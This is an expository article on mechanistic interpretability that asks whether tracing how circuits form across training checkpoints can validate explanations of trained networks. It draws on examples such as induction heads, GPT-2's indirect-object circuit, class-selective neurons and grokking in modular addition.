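# Validating mechanistic explanations by tracing how circuits form across training

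## Circuits, checkpoints and the question to be answered

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. Engineers design the procedure by which a network learns, but they do not write the algorithm it ends up running. Researchers have to work out that algorithm afterwards from the network's parameters, which can number in the billions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as the study of internal mechanisms in relation to behaviour.

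A typical mechanistic explanation identifies a few dozen parts of a network and assigns a job to each. Researchers usually arrive at it by examining the network after training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues observe in *Position* (2026) that most such analyses cover a single model, and often a single saved copy of it. Other researchers follow a mechanism through training, watching it form, blocking it, or tracing it to the training data. That history may be interesting without making an explanation of the finished network more credible.

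### How a transformer predicts text

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer in turn reads from these vectors and adds its result to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, but it lets a later layer use what an earlier one wrote. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

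Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head computes a query vector from the residual stream and compares it with a key vector from that position and every earlier one. Close matches receive most of the head's attention. The head's output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

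where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices learned in training. The attention pattern $A$ settles where information comes from; the two matrices settle what the head copies and in what form. An MLP block works on one position at a time and moves nothing between positions. Elhage and colleagues noted that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and that they had much less success in understanding them. Many of the best-known circuits consist mainly of attention heads.

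Training begins from random parameters. At each step the model reads a batch of text and predicts every next token in it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. Gradient descent then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers this loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The rule contains nothing about names, grammar or copying. Whatever machinery a model has for these came out of many thousands of such small corrections.

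### Induction heads

The simplest useful piece of such machinery takes two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the text contains token A followed by token B, then other material, then A again. A good guess for the next token is B. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers with two attention layers make this guess as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head acts at the position of B. It attends one position back and writes into B's residual stream the information that the preceding token was A.
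2. In the second layer, the induction head acts at the second A. Its query encodes the current token, A. Its keys encode what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at B matches, and the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B into its output, which raises the logit of B as the next token.

Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the pair of heads raises the logit of "sat". The second step depends on the key at each position carrying information about the token before it. A model with only one attention layer cannot do this, because its heads have no earlier head's output to read. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers.

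In larger models the matrices are harder to read, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined the induction head by what it does. They tested heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and if its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The definition doesn't specify how the head finds its target or what else it does on ordinary text.

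Induction heads are one candidate explanation for in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text in its input to better predict later text, without changing its parameters. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many passages, so a more negative number means the model gains more from the extra context. They also reported that induction heads and most of this ability appear together, abruptly, early in training.

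### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a richer example. It studies how GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name over the repeated one, and it ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

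Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit behind this. A circuit is a set of a network's components, with the connections between them, that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. Here, a component is one attention head or one MLP block. To find out what depends on a component, researchers ablate it, or remove its output. The crudest way is to set the output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average output as a fixed offset. They therefore replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This kept the grammar of the sentence but removed the information that one name occurred twice.

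Activation patching is a more precise method. The researcher runs the model on one input, records an internal activation, inserts it into a run on a second input, and measures the change in output. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested this on a 160-million-parameter model. They took the activation at "Alice" in "Mary and John ... Alice gave a drink to" and inserted it at the second "John" in the original sentence, across three middle layers. In the fully trained model, the average logit difference fell from 3.79 to −0.33, so information that the model needs passes through that position. Inserting random vectors of the same length gave −0.34, which means the patch's effect came almost entirely from disrupting the original activation rather than from the name "Alice". A large patching effect can therefore show where important information is without showing what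 it is.

Wang and colleagues used a variant called path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. Working backwards from the logits, they identified 26 attention heads in seven classes. Together these heads carry out a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

| Class of head | Position where it acts | Role in the example sentence |
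|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went", just after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals a repetition |
| Induction | second "John" | Gives the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | last token | Reads the signal and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | last token | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
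| Negative name mover | last token | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | last token | Takes over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

The label "S" stands for the subject, the repeated name. Some heads in this circuit copy names towards the output, and others suppress the repeated name so that the model doesn't predict it. These two functions matter most for the circuit's later history.

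Faithfulness is how closely a circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour on the task. To measure it, Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside the circuit, left the MLP blocks running, and compared average logit differences. The circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. The proposed algorithm relies on spotting the repeated name, so they also predicted that the model would fail when both names were repeated. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the sentence, the model ranked the wrong name first 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the standard sentences. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" instead did not cause this increase in errors.

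Other results were less tidy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. The induction heads supplied a pointer to a position instead of predicting the next token, as they do in the textbook account. The analysis also left out the MLP blocks, although the model fails the task without the ones after the first layer.

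### Checkpoints and repeated runs

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved at a given step of training. Each checkpoint is a working model, so a researcher can ablate the same head at step 1,000 and at step 100,000 and compare the effects. Static analysis examines one checkpoint, usually the last, while developmental analysis follows a mechanism across many.

Outside researchers can do this only where developers publish the intermediate copies. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of models built for this purpose, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000, by which point the model has read about 300 billion tokens. All sizes read the same data in the same order, and researchers can reconstruct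 every batch with a published script. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues chose Pythia for *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) because it offers this range of sizes with matching checkpoints.

Even so, 1,000 steps is a coarse interval, about 2.1 billion tokens. To locate an early change in IOI behaviour more precisely, Dahiya and Blondin used a separately trained model with checkpoints every 50 steps.

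The original Pythia suite also has just one run per size on each version of its data. Because the starting parameters and the arrangement of the data are partly random, a mechanism seen in one run may be due to chance. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added nine runs at each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size and about 7,000 new checkpoints. The new runs differ in initial parameters and in how documents fall into batches. Average accuracy was generally consistent from run to run, and only two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, were unstable. Runs with similar average accuracy could still answer individual questions differently. On two multiple-choice tests, agreement between runs levelled off at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

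The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, extend this material to larger and more recent systems. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with all intermediate checkpoints, the actual tokens used in base training, and the code and logs. Researchers need training data at this level of detail to trace a mechanism to its sources. OLMo's early checkpoints can be sparser than Pythia's, though. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that the first available checkpoint for the older OLMo-2 7B comes after a billion tokens, while Pythia has ten before that point. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter models with public checkpoints from the LLM360 project, one trained largely on natural language and the other with an emphasis on code.

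### What the history is supposed to support

A mechanistic explanation is a claim that component set C performs behaviour B by algorithm A. For IOI, C is the 26 heads, B is completing the sentence with the name that occurs once, and A is the three-step procedure. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work of making such a claim into decomposing the network, describing the parts and testing the description. They doubt that attention heads are natural units for decomposition, since a single head can serve several unrelated functions. If they are right, a claim can fail because the analyst divided the network into the wrong parts, even if the tests were run carefully.

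Explaining how a circuit arose is different from checking whether a description of the finished model is right. Biderman, Khan and colleagues draw the same distinction between "what computations does this model perform?" and "why did these computations develop?", and they regard the second question as more scientific. Answering one does not automatically answer the other. Two networks with identical parameters compute the same function however they were trained, so no fact about training can by itself make a description of the finished network true. Training history may even mislead researchers about the finished model. Dahiya and Blondin report that an earlier arrangement of heads shaped behaviour and was then replaced, and that it is not visible in the mature IOI circuit.

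Training history can still count as evidence. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one class of object, and they once seemed promising for explaining how the classifiers work. Later work, described in a position paper by Biderman and colleagues, found that these neurons harm performance and traced them to an early stage of training. The neurons did respond selectively, as first reported, but the inference that a capable network depends on them was wrong.

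The scope of the claim also affects what counts as evidence against it. Suppose another training run produces a model that uses different heads for the task. This is a counterexample to a claim about how models trained this way perform the task, at least if the claim names specific heads, but it is no objection to a claim about one particular model.

Training can provide evidence about the claim in three ways. One is to watch C form. If C performs B, then B should improve as C takes shape. If B appears well before C, something else must have performed it at that time. This test is limited because many things in a network develop together. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that early changes may occur at such similar steps in every run that little can be learned from their timing about which ones are connected, and they suggest that interventions may be necessary.

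Intervening means altering training so that C cannot form, or forms sooner, and observing what happens to B. This gives causal evidence, whereas watching training gives correlation. But the altered run produces a different network, which may produce B in another way, so the original model may have used C even if B survives without it. If B disappears, the intervention may have damaged something else that B needs.

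The remaining approach is to attribute C to data by finding the training examples that led to it. Biderman and colleagues argue that here too the literature confuses two questions. One is how much an example contributes on average across retraining runs with the data reshuffled. The other is how much it contributed to this particular model in its actual training run. Examples seen late in training tend to have more influence on the finished model, so the answers can differ for the same example, and only the second question is about the model whose circuit is in dispute.

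## What tests on a finished model leave open

Researchers ran all the ablation and patching tests of the IOI circuit on one finished model. If only one explanation could pass such tests, they would hardly need the model's training history to confirm it. Several groups have looked for rival explanations that pass equally well, first in networks small enough to check every candidate and then in language models.

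### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks made of layers of neurons, without attention, to compute logical functions. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation of this network must identify which neurons and connections compute the output, and which logic gates (AND, OR and so on) they implement.

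Interpretability researchers usually start from one of these two questions, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. Starting from the network, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each one, they looked for ways to assign logic gates to its neurons so that each neuron's activation always matched its gate's output. They found an average of 536 such assignments per sub-network, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

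They then started from the algorithm, writing down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searching for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate gates. To test a match, they changed a gate's value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Perfect matches numbered 159 and included some for each algorithm. The same parameters therefore counted as running two different algorithms, even under a test that intervenes on the network's internal states.

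As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with one interpretation. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not leave a single explanation either. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the count, up to about four functions.

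Perhaps so many descriptions fit because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise added in training. A language model's behaviour on thousands of sentences might rule out far more descriptions. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

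### Circuits that differ but do the same thing

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their pure copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. They drew the words from four bands, based on how often each word occurs in Pythia's training data, and added a mixed control condition. The same rule solved the task in every band.

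The circuits were found with ACDC, which goes through the connections between components and removes each one that barely affects the output. Running it on three fresh samples of words for each model and condition gave 75 circuits. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either. Average overlap between circuits for different frequency bands fell from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. In four of the five models, circuits for rarer words were also larger. Anyone comparing the diagrams might conclude that Pythia copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

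Makou and colleagues tested this by taking the connections common to all five conditions and adding those that ACDC had found in only one. If the added connections were specialized for rare words, they should have improved accuracy mainly on rare words. Instead, they improved accuracy on other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. The models' internal states were also interchangeable between bands. In the four larger models, copying the state at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another made the model output the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

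A test that can't detect differences would also have found none, so the researchers built a case with a real difference. They trained small transformers on two rules, copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorized pairing, and the prompt's first token determined which rule applied. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The same procedure found circuits for the two rules that overlapped by only 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

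The evidence for a shared copying mechanism is fairly strong, at least for the connections between components. A head could still process rare words differently internally, which this method would not detect. The result also depends on testing individual connections. When Makou and colleagues instead kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, which they describe as the usual practice, accuracy for the shared core rose by 0.22 to 0.85, so a high score obtained that way is weak evidence that the proposed connections are right.

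### Circuits that depend on the analyst's settings

The result in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is less reassuring. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how their high-risk systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would submit the same account. Mahale tested this on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small, varying seven choices, including the discovery method, type of ablation, evaluation metric and sample of prompts, and using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

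A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour sits and how many components take part. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in the late layers. Much of this variation came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The method therefore finds something about the model, but not reliably enough for two analysts to agree.

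Mahale also checked whether these circuits were interchangeable, as Makou and colleagues had found in Pythia. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not versions of one mechanism.

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 Small |
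| Main task | Copying a word | Indirect object identification |
| What changed between circuits | Word frequency and sample of words | Seven analysis settings |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the full model's, above 70 million parameters | From 0.51 to 0.95, depending on size |
| Typical overlap | 0.37 to 0.76 between bands | 0.04 |
| Agreement on individual examples | 78% to 93%, above 70 million parameters | 60%; kappa 0.015 |

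The two studies disagree largely because they compare different kinds of circuit. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and chose a threshold for each model that balanced size against accuracy. Mahale varied the method and accepted every circuit that passed a threshold. Only 13 of 3,960 combinations failed under one metric, which supplied more than half of the circuits. About a third of all the circuits had just ten of the model's 32,491 connections. The lowest accuracy was 0.51, which is little better than chance if the score depends on which of two names ranks higher, as is usual for IOI. Two circuits that perform at chance will succeed on different examples, which is not evidence that they contain rival mechanisms.

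That can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the large, accurate circuits. But the agreement figures in the two papers are closer than they look. The Pythia circuits averaged 88% accuracy at 1.4 billion parameters and 96% at 410 million. If their errors are unrelated, two circuits with 88% accuracy will agree on about 79% of examples ($0.88^2 + 0.12^2$), and two with 96% accuracy will agree on about 92%. The raw agreement of 78% to 93% is therefore roughly what unrelated errors would produce.

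The case for a single mechanism in Pythia therefore rests on the other tests, in which connections helped across bands and internal states could replace one another. Mahale did not run those tests on the IOI circuits, so the low kappa could mean either that the accurate circuits use different mechanisms or that the ablation itself causes scattered errors. Neither study supports treating the output of a single search as the model's one true circuit.

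### Groups of neurons

Some demonstrations involve a handful of neurons instead of a circuit. The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a 32-billion-parameter model, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. Yavuz used smaller models and could test every subset of a 12-neuron group, because there are only 4,096.

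Yavuz tested three models, each with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, on two-step questions such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("France" in this example). This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model initially preferred the right answer only slightly, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some of the data.

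In a 600-million-parameter model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had no such effect, and the result held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with values from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same activation whatever the question, and the model apparently depended on that constant signal. This second test on the finished model was enough to reject the explanation that the neurons held the answer, without evidence from training.

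### Whether it matters

Having several valid explanations of the same behaviour may be harmless. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic argument that an explanation may not need to be the only one if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. They point to an earlier dispute over a method for locating variables inside networks. Critics warned that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, in part, that people could still use the resulting explanation to predict and control the model's behaviour. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

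This reply works well for the copying circuits in Pythia, which gave similar results on every band, so a researcher could use any of them for most purposes. It works less well when people act on the part where the explanations differ. An auditor told that a behaviour sits in the early layers will look in a different place from one told that it sits in the late layers. Similarly, an explanation of IOI that left out the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small would describe the intact model adequately, but it would wrongly predict that ablating the main name movers destroys the behaviour.

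The choice between two explanations matters when they predict different results on inputs or interventions that nobody has tried. Researchers can test some of these predictions, but a large model allows an enormous number of tests, and an ablation puts the network in a state that never occurred in training.

### The argument for looking at training

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, argued that explanations of a trained model should also draw on evidence from its training. The title is Saphra's name for explaining a model from its final state alone. The essay compares this approach to biology before Darwin, when Europeans who saw a bird feeding a cuckoo's chick thought the bird was a generous host. Its evolutionary history made it look like the victim of a parasite instead.

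Saphra lists several ways in which a network's training history could mislead someone who studies only the finished model. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because the network used it early in training and no longer does. It may be a side effect that never had a use. One structure may also depend on another having formed first, or may have grown weak because a competing structure served the same function. Ablation should in principle expose a useless structure. But Saphra points out that researchers can often make only small interventions on particular units, and that a network may behave erratically under ablation for reasons unrelated to its normal strategy.

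Saphra's essay discusses the finding that words closely linked in a sentence's syntax have similar representations inside language models. Some researchers concluded that the models process sentences hierarchically, but the similarity could also arise because such words often occur together, as "football" and "match" do. Saphra argues that the order of learning supports the hierarchical account, because models learn local patterns first and learn long-distance dependencies more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases. This makes the account more plausible for language models in general, but it doesn't show that any particular model uses the similarity between representations.

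In another example, from Saphra's own research, text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into clusters that generalized differently. The team suspected that training runs had become trapped in separate regions of the loss surface. The finished models were equally compatible with the possibility that the worse cluster contained slower runs on their way to the better one. Checkpoints helped to distinguish these explanations. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others crossed to the better cluster. This is a good use of training history, but the disputed claim was itself about training.

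Saphra does not claim that every explanation needs evidence from earlier in training. Researchers can show that a neuron responds to some property of the input by studying only the finished model. A causal claim needs an intervention, and observing checkpoints can't replace it. The essay proposes that researchers take whatever analysis they apply to the last checkpoint and apply it to several earlier ones as well.

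Saphra also co-authored the position paper by Biderman and colleagues, which makes a broader argument. They treat a model as a snapshot of a training process, so an account of the process would apply to every model it produces. They would judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, redirect training that is going wrong and, eventually, design a procedure that reliably produces the properties they want. Most of this concerns general theory and control, so a description of one circuit in one model could be entirely correct without contributing to any of it.

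The paper mentions that a single explanation can be checked by comparing the trained network with the same network before training, which is a simple test. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into candidate features, have produced plausible-looking results on networks with random parameters. So have saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. If an interpretation looks just as convincing before training, its plausibility is no evidence that it describes something the network learned.

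### Neurons that respond to one class

The neurons in image classifiers that Biderman and colleagues cite as a warning are called class-selective. A common measure of selectivity is

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. It is tempting to read a neuron with a high score as the network's detector for that class.

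Earlier researchers had ablated selective neurons in finished networks, often with little effect on accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, thought this evidence was limited. If several neurons carry the same information, removing one will do little even if the information is essential. Ablation also can't test whether a network needed to learn selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened during training, adding a loss term that penalized or rewarded selectivity across the whole network.

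In ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In a second network, selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. The penalty also reduced selectivity in combinations of neurons, so it had not simply shifted there from individual neurons. Good classification evidently did not require neurons as selective as those training normally produces.

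Tests on finished networks left open why networks learn class-selective neurons at all. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked class selectivity while training ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch, or pass through the data. In the early and middle layers, it fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level, while in the last group of layers it stayed high.

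Ranadive and colleagues found that ablating selective neurons in the early and middle layers did more damage in the first epochs than later, though the pattern was unclear in one of the three groups of layers. They got stronger evidence by penalizing selectivity in these layers. A heavy penalty from the start reduced accuracy throughout training, but when they introduced the same penalty after one epoch or more, the network did almost as well as usual. They concluded that the selective neurons in these layers are a remnant of a brief period when such neurons help the network to learn. They suggest that later layers use these neurons as a crude shortcut early in training, but leave the mechanism open.

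The strength of the penalty probably explains most of the apparent conflict with the earlier finding that networks do better with less selectivity. Ranadive and colleagues also saw little effect at the penalty strength that had worked best in ResNet18, and serious harm appeared at ten to twenty times that strength.

The example is a good case for studying training history, but a narrower one than it first appears. Tests on the finished network had already shown that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers were dispensable. Ranadive and colleagues repeated the test and found that removing the most selective neurons in those layers did less damage than removing neurons at random. In the last layers it did more damage, so selective neurons there do matter to the finished classifier. Training history explained why the dispensable neurons exist and made the negative result easier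 to believe, but it did not overturn a description that had survived ablation.

### What the final parameters settle

A finished model's parameters fix its computation, so nothing that happened earlier in training can make a description of that computation right or wrong. This limits what training history can be evidence for. If two explanations agree about every possible input and every possible intervention on the finished model, no checkpoint can reveal which one the model "really" uses, because they don't differ about anything the model does. Some of the 85 XOR circuits may be like this. Each can compute XOR by itself, and a complete description of the network would list them all, regardless of which formed first.

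When two explanations of a model agree on every test run so far, they usually still differ on tests nobody has run, and researchers want to know which is more likely to pass the next one. The model's parameters determine which explanation is right, but nobody can simply read the answer off them. Training history can be evidence about the answer, just as a building's construction records can help an engineer work out which walls carry weight.

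Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, and ablating either one destroys it. In explanation A, the components work in series, with the second reading the output of the first. In explanation B, they work side by side, and a later component needs both. Both explanations fit every ablation result equally well, and a researcher considers them equally likely before looking at any checkpoints.

If A is right, the second component has little to do until the first exists, so the researcher gives a probability of 0.9 that the first will form earlier. If B is right, either could form first, or both could appear between the same two checkpoints, so the researcher gives that order a probability of 0.3. The checkpoints then show that the first component did form earlier. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities:

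$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{order})}{P(B \mid \text{order})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{order} \mid A)}{P(\text{order} \mid B)} = 1 \times \frac{0.9}{0.3} = 3$$

The odds move from even to 3 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 75%. This is useful but far from conclusive. If the researcher had started with odds of 4 to 1 against A, B would still be slightly more likely after the same observation. If the first component had not formed earlier, the ratio would have been 0.1 to 0.7, or 7 to 1 in favour of B.

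A direct test on the finished model would usually be more useful than checkpoints. Blocking only the connection from the first component to the second should destroy the behaviour under A and leave it intact under B. Checkpoints are most useful when such a test is impractical, or when its result is hard to interpret because other components compensate.

The calculation also depends on how the researcher chooses the probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The researcher has to choose them before seeing the order in which the components form, since anyone who already knows the order can find reasons why their preferred explanation predicted it. Choosing them also requires some account of how training builds mechanisms. Suppose the first component is easier to learn, so that it would form earlier however the two are connected. Explanation B then also predicts the observed order with a probability of 0.9,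 so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Repeating the run with ten different seeds would not help, because both explanations predict the same order for every run.

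## Small networks whose learned algorithm can be written down

Researchers can most easily predict how a mechanism should form when they study small networks trained on arithmetic. For these networks, they can write the proposed algorithm as a formula, test it on every possible input, and use it to calculate what should change as the network learns.

### Grokking and modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo the prime 113. The network receives two numbers and an equals sign and should output their sum. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

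The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, so it had memorized answers without learning to add. After about 10,000 epochs, its test accuracy climbed rapidly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw it in these networks only when they used weight decay or some other form of regularization. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which favours solutions that need only small parameters. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and the losses on training and test pairs fell together.

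The algorithm they found in the trained network treats numbers as angles:

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, places the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\alpha = w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. It places $b$ at the angle $\beta = w_k b$ in the same way. The vectors hold the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine the two angles, using the identities

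$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma = w_k c$, the output layer computes a score, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With $k = 1$, the cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2 on the circle. The third step gives 2 a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 a score of 0.62, and the remaining numbers negative scores.

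With 113 numbers on the circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 at a single frequency, too close to the right answer's 1 for a confident prediction. The network therefore runs the calculation at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. A wrong answer may come close at one frequency, but not at all five. In the small example, adding $k = 2$ raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers the best wrong answer's to 0.40.

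Nanda and colleagues tested this description on the finished network. A weighted sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP block, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency, and replacing their activations with values from fitted formulas did not change accuracy.

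### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then turned two of the ablations into progress measures, quantities derived from a proposed mechanism that track its growth before behaviour changes. Both treat the logits as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in $a + b$ at the five key frequencies. It falls as the proposed mechanism becomes able to solve the task on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It is low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the key frequencies.

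The measures divided training into three phases. Each step used all the training pairs at once, so an epoch is also a step.

| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

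The training and test losses both stayed flat during the 8,000 steps of circuit formation, while the sum of the squared parameters fell. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network gradually built the circular mechanism alongside its memorized answers. Test accuracy jumped later, when weight decay removed the memorized part.

Tests on the finished network showed that its performance depended on the five frequencies. The trajectory shows that the network began to rely on them thousands of steps before its test accuracy improved. This counts against an earlier suggestion that training moves randomly among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalizes. The order also makes it less likely that the key frequencies were a by-product of generalization. But both measures use only the logits, so they provide no evidence about how the network turns two separate inputs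 into waves in their sum.

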